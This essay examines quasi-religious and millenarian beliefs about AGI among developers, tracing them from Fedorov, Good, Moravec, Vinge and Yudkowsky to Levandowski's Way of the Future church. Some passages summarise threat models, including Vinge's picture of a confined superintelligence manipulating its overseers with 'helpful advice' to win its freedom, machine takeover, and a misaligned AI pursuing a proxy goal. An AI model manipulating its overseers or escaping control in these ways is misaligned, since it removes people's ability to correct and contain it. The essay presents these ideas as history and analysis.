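# Quasi-religious and eschatological beliefs about AGI among its developers

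## What makes a belief about AGI quasi-religious?

Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe it in religious terms, such as gods, demons, salvation and the end of the world. Scholars of religion were writing about the resemblance in the 2000s, when it appeared mostly in popular science books, and critics now use the comparison against the heads of large companies. "Developers" here means the founders, executives and researchers of organisations that build these systems, not the investors and commentators around them.

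Quasi-religious beliefs about AGI vary widely. In 2015 the engineer Anthony Levandowski filed papers to incorporate a religious body, Way of the Future. Its purposes included "understanding and worship" of a Godhead based on AI, according to the University of Chicago Divinity School. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Financial Times that the company's ultimate goal was "magic intelligence in the sky", according to a headline in The Decoder.

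Both men were talking about a machine that nobody had built, and both used words that people usually reserve for something higher than themselves. But one was founding a church, and the other was giving an interview about raising money from Microsoft. The label "quasi-religious" covers both, since it means only that something resembles religion in its structure, language, ritual or function, whether or not it involves the supernatural. Such a loose label is easy to use against people, so narrower terms are helpful.

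### The machine in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though companies disagree about exactly what qualifies. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues trace the term to Mark Gubrud, who wrote in 1997 about systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can work in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. They add that people often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on the paper's scoring scheme.

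These definitions are mundane. A model could satisfy all of them and leave institutions such as property ownership and elections in place. Expecting AGI by 2030 is therefore a claim about what a machine will be able to do, and that claim alone is not religious.

The comparison with religion rests mostly on superintelligence and the singularity, and much less on AGI itself. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Companies now use the word in their names. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had rebranded its AI efforts as Meta Superintelligence Labs, and that Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-founded a start-up called Safe Superintelligence. The singularity is a point at which AI improves itself so fast that the human future changes beyond prediction. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes the version that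 the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized, in which people become able at about the same time to copy their minds into machines and live forever.

### Beliefs about the end

An eschatology is a set of beliefs about the final state of the world and what people must therefore do now. In TIME's *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026), Liz Bucar, writing from within religious studies, emphasizes that what people think is coming determines what they feel obliged to do today. In her account, people can have an eschatology without being religious, and her examples are two American politicians. For the democratic socialist Zohran Mamdani, the good future is something to build, with free childcare and free buses. For Stephen Miller, an architect of the country's immigration crackdown, it is something lost that sealing the border and mass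 deportations can bring back.

If Bucar is right, even an advocate of free buses has an eschatology, so it is unremarkable that an AI executive has one. Her account still gives a reason to examine the executive's, because a picture of the end carries obligations, and few people are as well placed to act on them.

Millenarianism is the narrower belief that a total, imminent and collective transformation of life on earth is coming. The classic description is in *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, where Cohn (1957), a historian of medieval sects, listed five marks of the salvation that such movements expect. It is collective, because the faithful enjoy it together; terrestrial, because it happens on earth instead of in heaven; imminent, meaning both soon and sudden; total, because the new order will be perfect, not just better; and miraculous, because supernatural agencies bring it about or help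 to.

The more ambitious talk about AGI fits part of this list. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is more collective than the paradise Cohn's sects imagined, since theirs was for the faithful. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), however, argues that the salvation on offer is selective, open to those who can afford the technology. A singularity within a decade or two would be soon and sudden. It would also happen on earth, at least at first, although Moravec and Kurzweil describe minds later living in cyberspace and spreading across the cosmos.

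People who otherwise sound alike can differ in whether they expect total change. An executive who expects cures for most diseases and very fast economic growth is predicting only an improvement, however large, while one who expects the end of death and scarcity is much closer to what Cohn meant by "total".

Beliefs about AGI don't meet Cohn's requirement that salvation be miraculous, because developers expect it to come from chips, data and algorithms. Geraci observes that the writers he groups under the name "Apocalyptic AI" almost uniformly reject the God of Judaism and Christianity while keeping the themes of salvation. Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, concludes that the agent of salvation need only be superhuman. She reached this view through Theosophists who awaited a World Teacher and took guidance from wise Masters in the Himalayas. Superintelligence is superhuman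 by definition, so belief in it would seem to qualify under her wording.

The fit is still awkward because, in Wessinger's definition, human helpers follow the superhuman agent's will and plan. AI developers are trying to build the agent to their own plan, and some worry that it will have a will. CenSAMM, a research centre on such movements, uses a broader definition in its reference work *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), which counts secular movements as millenarian, especially those that draw on religious themes without saying so. Whether a believer in the singularity is a millenarian thus depends heavily on one adjective, which scholars loosened for reasons unrelated to AI.

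### Content and function

The dispute over whether to call beliefs about AGI quasi-religious rests on an older dispute about what religion is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* sorts definitions of religion into two groups. Definitions in the first group are based on content, meaning what people believe in. The anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as belief in spiritual beings. Another anthropologist, Clifford Geertz, required some conception of the general order of existence, and considered an activity without one secular however intensely people felt about it. Definitions in the second group are based on function, meaning what the practices do for people. The sociologist Émile Durkheim counted as religion whatever practices unite a group into a single moral community, and the theologian Paul Tillich counted whatever dominant concern organises a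 person's values.

A belief can be religious by function or by content without being both. Marxism and nationalism can be religions by function but not by content. A Thai villager who wears an amulet against forest spirits believes in the supernatural, but Durkheim would call the amulet magic rather than religion, and for Tillich it answers an everyday worry, not an ultimate one.

Different definitions of religion classify beliefs about AGI differently. A hypothetical researcher moves city, chooses her friends, stops saving for a pension and puts off having children, all because she expects superintelligence within a few years. She easily meets Tillich's test of ultimate concern, and if her colleagues live the same way and hold one another to it, the group meets Durkheim's test of a moral community. She fails Tylor's test because she believes in no gods or spirits. Another hypothetical person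 says over dinner that AI will be a god, and means it, but goes back to selling advertising software in the morning, so his belief has no effect on how he lives, even if its content is religious.

Whether a godlike AI satisfies a definition of religion by content depends on how strict the definition is. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, proposes that religions concern things that are "superempirical", meaning neither empirical nor the product of anything empirical. A computer in a data centre is both, so his definition would exclude even Levandowski's Godhead, despite the worship. A looser definition that required only a person-like being that followers can revere and petition might include it.

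Functional definitions have the opposite defect and include nearly everything. The same encyclopedia notes that people have applied them to capitalism, white supremacy, anti-racism and celebrity fandom, and that finding religion everywhere this way is a product of the definition. So a critic who calls AGI belief a religion because it gives people community and purpose has a point, but a smaller one than it sounds, because many football clubs also provide both.

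### How the end comes

Millenarians disagree about how the perfected world will come about, and these differences are likely to affect how they behave. Wessinger distinguished two kinds of millennialism (used here interchangeably with millenarianism), which she explained for PBS. Catastrophic millennialists believe that society and human beings are so corrupt that a cataclysm must destroy everything before salvation can begin. Progressive millennialists are more hopeful about human nature. They believe that humanity is improving and that people can build the perfected world by working in line with a higher plan.

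Kurzweil is the obvious progressive example from AI. According to Geraci, he believes in a law of accelerating returns, under which orderly systems such as human culture must grow exponentially, and he expects that growth to rescue people from slow learning, forgetting and death without any destruction having to come first. Progressive movements are not always peaceful, however. Wessinger had assumed they were until contributors to a book she edited brought her counterexamples, including Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about thirty million people starved.

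A clear catastrophic example is harder to find among developers. The nearest may be the view that Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* attributes to Google co-founder Larry Page: the cosmos is naturally evolving towards digital life, this is good, and people should not try to stop it. As the catastrophic type requires, a better order replaces the existing one. But the change would look like a cataclysm mainly to people who expect to lose by it. On this account, Page thinks the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free, and he does not call the human world wicked or say that it must be destroyed.

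Thelot instead finds the catastrophic pattern in the warnings of those who fear AI, and claims that their story makes the cataclysm both inevitable and necessary for paradise. This seems mistaken, because in Thelot's own summary of the story, a researcher prevents humanity's demise by solving the alignment problem (getting an AI to share human values). The disaster is therefore not inevitable, and nobody in the story needs it to happen.

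Those warnings belong to a third type. Wojcik (2011), in *Avertive Apocalypticism*, called beliefs "avertive" if they hold that destruction is close but the right action can prevent it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, is a fair example. He works on making it less likely that AI kills all humans, and according to Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, he wrote in September 2026 that he and others earnestly believe this could happen, and he put the odds above ten per cent.

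This classification covers secular beliefs as well as religious ones, so fitting it does not make a belief religious. Wojcik's main cases are religious, such as the Bayside movement in New York, whose members said the rosary to hold off a comet and a third world war. But he also includes Jonathan Schell's book on nuclear war, *The Fate of the Earth*, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, where the remedy was disarmament or activism and did not depend on divine approval. Hubinger's position is far closer to Schell's than to Bayside's. A developer's position is closer to the religious cases if they also believe that a perfected world will follow once people have averted the disaster. Wojcik calls that combination avertive millennialism. Some developers hold both beliefs, and the types overlap enough that one person may sound progressive at one time and avertive at another.

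### What would count as evidence

Much of the argument about religion in AI goes wrong because people confuse four kinds of evidence: what developers say, what rituals they take part in, what they sincerely believe, and how those beliefs change their decisions.

Language is the easiest evidence of quasi-religious belief to collect and the hardest to interpret. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, describes hearing Elon Musk predict that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn first took this as economics, then decided it was an eschatological vision. Kahn also quotes Peter Thiel calling Musk a grandmaster of sales. The remark could therefore be a forecast, a prophecy or a sales pitch, and we can't tell which from the wording alone.

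Public language can also understate what people think. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, quotes him and notes that some readers suspected a publicity stunt. His account of private conversations rests on his word alone, though Hubinger's public support makes the stunt theory less plausible.

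Performing a ritual takes more commitment than using a religious metaphor. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, told Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion* that AI discourse borrows heavily from religion, but that there is a fear of doing the "things" of religion, such as prayers and icons. If she is right, a group of engineers who perform a rite are doing something most of their peers avoid, though they may be doing it as a joke or to please their boss.

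Sincere beliefs can be further divided using a distinction Truthdig borrows from philosophy, between descriptive claims about what is the case and normative claims about what ought to be. A person can be quite sure that AI will displace humanity and be appalled by it. Hubinger and Page both envision machines of enormous power, but Hubinger fears them while Page welcomes them.

Whether a belief changes decisions matters most to everyone outside the companies. Coxon thought the danger extreme and left. Hubinger thinks so too, but was still at Anthropic when he said it. Gilman reports that Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who works on methods for supervising AI, said the people who work most closely with the technology are the most alarmed, and that competitive pressure keeps them building it anyway. People with much the same belief therefore act in opposite ways, and Marks's explanation for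 staying doesn't depend on eschatology. To show that a belief changed a decision, one would have to know what the person would have done without it. From the outside, an executive who races towards AGI because he thinks the millennium is near looks a lot like one who does it because a rival might get there first.

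## Where did the idea of salvation through machines come from?

The hope that science could abolish death is older than the computer. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's one common task was to bring every dead ancestor back to life by scientific means. He was a devout Orthodox Christian who thought God had left the resurrection of the dead to people. Each generation would restore the one before it, back to the first. The earth could not hold everyone who had ever lived, so he also wanted people to settle other worlds. After his death, his followers collected his papers as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*.

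Later writers on AI promised much the same things as Fedorov, but in his scheme people do all the work. A statistician proposed a machine that would do it for them some sixty years later.

### The last invention

Irving John Good, who worked on German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

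I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

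Good's argument is weakest in assuming that machines can keep designing better machines. Each improvement may be harder to make than the last, and if the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability, the intelligence explosion will slow to a stop. Good treated the explosion as certain. He also guessed that anyone who could build a machine with ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the cost.

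Others before Good had thought that machines might take over. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Good added a mechanism for this and the idea that humanity needed it to happen. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat links the second idea to Good's war work, because Good had seen computers help defeat one mortal threat and by the 1960s there was another. Barrat admits that the connection between Bletchley Park and the essay is indirect.

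Good also guessed that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". This reverses Genesis, where God makes man in his own image, and coming from an atheist it sounds more like a joke than a creed. But he did hope for rescue from war and other human troubles, though he did not offer anyone eternal life.

### Minds as software

The roboticist Hans Moravec added immortality to the idea of salvation through machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he imagined a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain one layer at a time, writes a program that behaves exactly like each layer, and cuts away the tissue once the program has taken over. Once the skull is empty, the patient wakes up in a mechanical body.

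The patient survives this operation only if a person is a pattern rather than a particular piece of matter, as Moravec and Kurzweil both believed. Geraci explains that this premise allowed them to promise resurrection as well as an escape from death, because future minds with enough computing power could simulate the dead in such detail that the copies would be as good as the originals. Kurzweil has said that he hopes to bring back his own father, which would be carrying out Fedorov's task by computer. Anyone who rejects the premise will think that the surgeon has killed the patient and built a copy that wrongly believes it survived.

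The "children" of Moravec's title are the robots. He expected them to go their own way eventually and leave humanity to fade, an outcome that some developers still defend. Only people who uploaded their minds and went along would be saved. He seems not to have worried much about how the robots would behave in the meantime. Geraci reports that Moravec expected robots to give people a "comfortable tribalism" like the Garden of Eden, and thought antisocial software would sell poorly and soon go out of production.

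### The singularity gets a date

At a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from a close link between people and computers, or from biology.

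The mathematician Stan Ulam recalled John von Neumann using the word "singularity" in the 1950s to describe accelerating technology, though Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge had first published the idea in 1983, in the magazine Omni, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. To him, the singularity was essentially the arrival of minds greater than ours, after which human models of the world would stop working.

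Good had imagined a docile machine, but Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that locking it up would fail too. A person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly could surely, within a few years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Strict built-in rules would make the machine less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Laws would fail for a similar reason, he thought, because banning something so useful only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

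Vinge thought human extinction was possible, and perhaps not the scariest possibility. He could also imagine a universe full of "benevolent gods", and said he might wish to become one. But he doubted that even the best outcome would give people what they wanted. A mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that grew enough would feel little kinship with the person who had wanted to live forever.

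Unlike most prophets, Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Improvements in computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and the machines, however powerful, would never become conscious. In 2007 he devoted a talk to the possibility that the singularity would not happen.

Kurzweil kept the idea of the singularity but dropped most of the dread. He also predicted what would come after it, which Vinge had said could not be done. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast human-level machine intelligence for 2029 and the singularity for 2045. Good's deadline, the end of the twentieth century, passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge's is four years away, and neither of Kurzweil's dates has arrived.

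Kurzweil also brought these ideas to a mass audience. Geraci cites a Rolling Stone profile, a documentary that sold out at the Tribeca Film Festival, and the founding of Singularity University in California. Moravec had first published on mind uploading in a science-fiction magazine in 1978.

### A Christian inheritance?

David Noble, a historian of technology, argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that engineers had been pursuing salvation for a thousand years. In his account, early Christians thought the practical arts made life easier for fallen people but had no bearing on their salvation. From about the ninth century, some thinkers in western Europe came to believe that these arts could help restore the perfection Adam had lost. Noble traced this project through Francis Bacon to the rocket builders, genetic engineers and AI researchers of the twentieth century. On this view,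 a programmer who wants to free the mind from the body is continuing a Christian project, probably without knowing it.

Geraci bases his case on a comparison of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation, with the books of Moravec, Kurzweil and a few others. Both groups of texts divide the world in two, the apocalypses into good and evil and the robotics books into mind and body. In both, the present order is unbearable, either because the righteous suffer or because the body holds back the mind. The righteous exchange their sinful flesh for glorified, angelic bodies, while people in Moravec's account exchange theirs for machines. The apocalypses end with God establishing a kingdom purified of evil, and the robotics books end with intelligent machines turning the cosmos into an enormous thinking computer. Both endings are certain, the first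 because God has planned it and the second because evolution guarantees it.

The parallels with religion are close, and proponents sometimes encourage the comparison. Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. Geraci goes further and says that these beliefs result from the apocalyptic beliefs around them, but resemblance alone can't establish that. People who don't want to die might come up with similar remedies independently.

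His best evidence for a cultural cause is Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when the first industrial robots entered factories, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Yet Japanese robotics did not become apocalyptic. This is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in more than religion. Some western authors also don't fit the pattern. Kevin Warwick, for instance, expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

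Vinge's 1993 paper lists thirty sources, including Good, Moravec and nine works of science fiction, but no theologians and no Fedorov. Noble's medieval monks may still have shaped the culture in which these men grew up, but that is much harder to demonstrate than a citation. Fedorov's influence is easier to see later, when the computer scientist Ben Goertzel took the name "cosmism" from the Russian tradition that Fedorov began and applied it to a future in which people merge with technology.

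Goertzel's cosmism supplies the C in TESCREAL, an acronym that the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined in 2023 for a bundle of seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism. Torres calls it a secular religion that has shaped all the major AI companies. The philosopher Seth Lazar objected, in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, that the account ignores many strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. Good is a case in point. He told a former student in 1996 that artificial neural networks had moved him to write his essay, according to Barrat, and that is a research interest with no obvious religious content. (Whether a religious ancestry would count against a belief is another matter, since a forecast can have embarrassing grandparents and still be right.)

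### An interim meaning of life

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, did the most to bring these ideas from books to laboratories. He first came across the word "singularity" in a book by Vinge. At seventeen, he wrote a mailing-list post, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), announcing a web page that included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

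In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) concluded that humanity's role in the cosmos was to "become or create our successors". He considered this an interim answer because he thought people were not clever enough to work out the real one. He reasoned that every past generation had been wrong about deep questions because nobody had yet discovered the necessary arguments, and that his own generation was surely wrong too. He therefore thought the sensible goal was to create a mind that could do better.

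In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) hoped for what he called the Apotheosis, endless growth for every human being and "life without bound, without end". That is salvation in nearly the full sense, but he did not put his own salvation first. In a mailing-list exchange called *Re: Artilects & stuff*, another member asked him to compare causing a singularity that killed him with uploading and living forever. He gave the first twenty "emotional points" and the second five.

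Yudkowsky (2000) gave a more practical argument for haste in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He reasoned that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could only choose which came first. He expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, to lead to a short global war, whereas a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also argued that delay would condemn people then alive to die of old age, and all four of his grandparents were still living. Even if a superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, he thought that dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

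Yudkowsky anticipated the comparison with religion and tried to prevent it. He wrote that the singularity was a natural event that people would cause by pressing buttons, and that his allies were not "sitting in a circle chanting over a computer". He said people with religious motives were welcome to help but should ideally mention them at most once. He conceded that he might be a fanatic but promised not to be a stupid one. His insistence on natural causes deserves to be taken seriously, but it concerns only how he thought the singularity would come about. He also wrote that he was working to end death, poverty and every other evil permanently, and that because of this he could look any suffering person in the eye, a kind of assurance people have long found in religion.

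### The break with hope

The argument for haste relied on the machine being good. Yudkowsky had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be super-ethical, but by the time he revised the *Principles* in 2001, he wrote that things had become more complicated. *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length work of that year, argued that designers would have to build benevolence in. When someone on a mailing list asked him about the purpose of life, he recommended his old FAQ but called it "a bit obsolete" in light of the new work.

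By 2010 Yudkowsky's organisation, still called the Singularity Institute, had changed its purpose. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, he, Salamon and colleagues gave its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he illustrated his worry with an AI trained to value happy, smiling humans. While the AI is weak, it makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Once it is clever enough, it fills the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. He argued that intelligence by itself does nothing to prevent this, and that people may have to get the design right on the first attempt. By 2026, Religion News Service reported, he was arguing that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI, and that only law can prevent this.

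He stopped expecting that building the machine soon would save people, but he still wanted what it was supposed to bring. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) found perfect health and immortality still among his ambitions for humanity. He came to fear the machine because he continued to believe it would be immensely powerful.

Good had changed his mind in much the same way before him, in private. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award in 1998, he wrote a short biography of himself in the third person. In it, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his famous opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines, and that "we are lemmings". Nobody read the biography out at the ceremony. It is known only through Barrat, who quoted it from a copy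 he got from Good's former assistant.

### Into the laboratories

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to bring the singularity about, and the Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. From 2006 it held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The investor Peter Thiel paid for much of this. His speaker biography at Southern Methodist University lists the institute's AI research among the work he funds, and according to the database LittleSis, he also funded the conference.

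LittleSis also reports that Demis Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and secured his backing for DeepMind, the AI company Hassabis founded in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In Hassabis's own account, which Business Insider took from the New York Times, they met at a party in Thiel's house, and Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, he talked about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which nominally have the same value. Thiel invited the three founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

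Both versions can be true if Thiel gave the party for people at the conference. The chess story rests on Hassabis's memory alone, but there is other evidence that one investor supported both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind. This shared support shows that the singularity circle gave DeepMind access to money. It doesn't show that Thiel or Hassabis was looking for salvation, and Hassabis says chess got him the meeting.

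The evidence linking Yudkowsky to OpenAI's founding is a statement by Sam Altman. According to Religion News Service, Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start the company. Altman was there, so his account carries some weight. But he was one of several founders, and Yudkowsky regards the founding of OpenAI as a catastrophe, so Altman may have been sincerely grateful or may have been needling an opponent.

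Altman holds at least one belief that goes back to Moravec. In 2018 he was one of 25 people who had signed up with a company called Nectome to have their brains preserved, and Truthdig quotes him as saying, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud." There is no record of where he picked up the idea, but by then it was in films and bestsellers, so he could easily have come across it without Yudkowsky.

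The dates also complicate the idea that Yudkowsky passed a gospel of salvation to the laboratories. In *Conjuring the End*, Schwarz (2025) dates the invocation of eschatology in Silicon Valley to roughly the preceding decade, but Yudkowsky was writing about apotheosis in the 1990s and had largely changed his message by the time DeepMind or OpenAI existed. DeepMind started in the year his institute described its work as preventing a catastrophe, and OpenAI started in 2015. OpenAI's founders could have taken from him a belief that AGI was possible and enormously important, and either hope or fear would then have been reason enough to want to build it themselves.

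## What was the Way of the Future church?

Anthony Levandowski set up Way of the Future in 2015 as a church for the kind of machine that Good and Kurzweil had imagined. He worked on Google's self-driving cars, and the University of Chicago Divinity School describes him as a rising star of that industry at the time. In its account, thousands of other AI specialists had equally grandiose visions, but he was unusual in filing articles of incorporation for his.

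### The filings

Way of the Future drew no public attention for two years, until Wired's Backchannel section found its papers among state filings in September 2017. Levandowski was by then at the centre of a legal battle between Uber and Waymo, Google's self-driving business. Solon (2017) reported the find in The Guardian and quoted the corporation's purpose, which was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society through understanding and worshipping it. The church did not respond to her questions.

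The church worded its purpose differently in its papers for the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) quotes the purpose there as "the realization, acceptance, and worship" of a Godhead made from computer hardware and software. Both versions include worship, but only the federal one includes acceptance, which is the closest of these terms to what Levandowski later preached.

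The church's tax returns show a very small organisation. Siviq, a website that republishes the tax data of American non-profits, has the first return, which covers 2015. It lists Levandowski as dean, working five hours a week, and John Gardner, the secretary, and Lior Ron, the treasurer and chief executive, working three hours each. None of them drew a salary. The church reported no income, expenses, assets or charitable activities. An accountant signed the return on 30 October 2017, nearly two years after the period it covered and about a month after the press discovered the church, so the weekly hours may have been estimated long afterwards. The church filed the form for private foundations, although American law generally exempts churches from filing annual returns.

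The church had $175,172 in its account in 2017 and the same amount when it closed, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted on Slashdot. It is unclear who gave the money. By Siviq's figures, the church took in one dollar in 2019 and spent nothing. Levandowski could have been paying expenses himself, but the accounts show no sign of collections from a congregation or rent for a meeting place.

### The doctrine of transition

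Levandowski, whom TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI* called a "would-be prophet", set out his beliefs in a long interview that Wired published in November 2017. He began by predicting that people would one day build an AI more intelligent than themselves, though "not next week or next year", as Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church* quoted him. Many of his colleagues would have accepted that forecast.

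He said such a machine would "effectively be a god", though not in the sense of making lightning or causing hurricanes. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein quotes his reason: if a machine were a billion times smarter than any person, "what else are you going to call it?"

Levandowski's forecast could be entirely right without giving anyone a reason to worship the AI, which could instead be called a very good computer. Pocket calculators already beat everyone at long division, and people don't worship them. Levandowski presumably meant an AI that surpassed people in every kind of intelligence, and it might be able to do almost anything. But it could also be cruel or indifferent to people, and worshippers have usually wanted more from a god than intelligence.

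It does give people a reason to prepare, and preparation was the more distinctive part of Levandowski's teaching. The church's statement of beliefs, quoted in HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision*, calls for a "peaceful and respectful transition" after which humans would no longer run the planet alone but would share control with machines. Levandowski took the transfer of control as given but thought people could still influence how it went, so he wanted them to be on good terms with the new power by the time it arrived.

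Big Think quotes Levandowski as hoping that the machine would regard people as "beloved elders" whom it respected and looked after, and that it would think, "Humans should still have rights, even though I'm in charge." He wanted humanity to survive, unlike developers who would accept its replacement.

This is still worse for people than the church's written beliefs, in which people and machines share power. In the interview, the machine holds power and people keep only the rights it chooses to respect. They would be like an elderly parent living with a kind and much stronger child, with no protection if the child stopped being kind.

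How people fare therefore depends on the machine's character, and in Big Think's reading, Levandowski expected people to program it to adore them. Good had hoped for a docile machine, while Vinge had argued that a superhuman one would be nobody's tool. Levandowski agreed with Vinge that the machine would end up in charge, but he shared some of Good's optimism because he thought its affection could protect people after they lost control. Yudkowsky had taken up roughly the problem of how to build affection into a machine in 2001, and nobody had solved it by 2017.

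It is also an odd basis for worship. Levandowski's followers would have had to design their god's character before trying to please it, whereas believers normally worship a god whose character is already settled.

The European Academy of Religion and Society's *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past* calls Levandowski's creed a "fear-induced religion", but Big Think reports that one of his aims was to "decrease fear of the unknown". The two descriptions are compatible, because he advised people to make friends with their future ruler and had probably thought about what might happen if they didn't.

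### Closure and relaunch

Levandowski started to close the church in June 2020, according to California filings that TechCrunch found, and it dissolved at the end of that year. Epstein dates the closure to February 2021, when the news came out. All of the church's money went to the NAACP Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil-rights law organisation. Levandowski told TechCrunch that he had been considering closure long before the donation. Futurism's *Artificial Intelligence-Worshipping Church Officially Shuts Down* reports that he credited the Black Lives Matter movement as an inspiration and still supported the church's mission.

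Siviq's summary of the 2020 return lists expenses of only $33,674, which doesn't fit with a donation of $175,172. This may be an error in the data, because Siviq had not finished extracting the details of that return. Siviq does list the church as having $175,172 at the end of 2019 and nothing a year later, which is consistent with the donation.

The church closed as Levandowski's criminal case was ending. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google. In January 2021, after the church had closed, Donald Trump pardoned him on the last night of his first term, and Levandowski never went to prison. According to Epstein, Peter Thiel was among those who encouraged the pardon.

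In May 2021, The Next Web's *The Church of AI is dead* reported no sign that the church's founder wanted to revive it. He revived it in November 2023, on Bloomberg's programme AI IRL. In 2017 he had spoken of a god that people would build in the future. A year after the release of ChatGPT, he said that people were "actually creating" things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything", and that might guide people as a god would.

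The relaunched church's aims sounded milder than the original's. Business Insider reported that the church was meant to help people understand AI more deeply and build a "spiritual connection" with it. According to DailyAI's *Levandowski relaunches his "Way of the Future" AI church* (2023), Levandowski kept the word "church" because he believes AI will fulfil many of the expectations that religions have.

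Levandowski also told Bloomberg that the church already had "a couple thousand people". Business Insider, Epstein and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023), a Baylor University record of religious groups and events, all repeat the number, but its only basis is Levandowski's own remark. It is also unclear what these people were doing. Business Insider says they were trying to form a spiritual connection with AI, which might describe subscribers to a newsletter. Epstein says they joined Levandowski in "a kind of worship", which would require something closer to a congregation.

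The relaunched church has no documented activity from 2024 to 2026, and no services, teachings or later membership figures have come to light. Levandowski had created Pronto, which works on self-driving vehicles for mines and industrial sites. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive of Uber, was close to buying it. Kalanick's new company, Atoms, has since hired Levandowski, according to The Next Web's *Uber put $100m into the company that hired Anthony Levandowski*.

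### How much of a church was it?

Way of the Future was a legal entity with a dean and a bank balance, but it had very little else that people associate with a church. In 2017 Levandowski planned a gospel called "The Manual", public worship ceremonies and probably a place to hold them. A press report from around that time, reposted by The Aquila Report, found no worshippers, scripture or rituals. When the church closed, The Verge wrote in an article carried by TechYes that it had never had regular meetings or a building. Levandowski does not seem to have published The Manual, if he ever wrote it.

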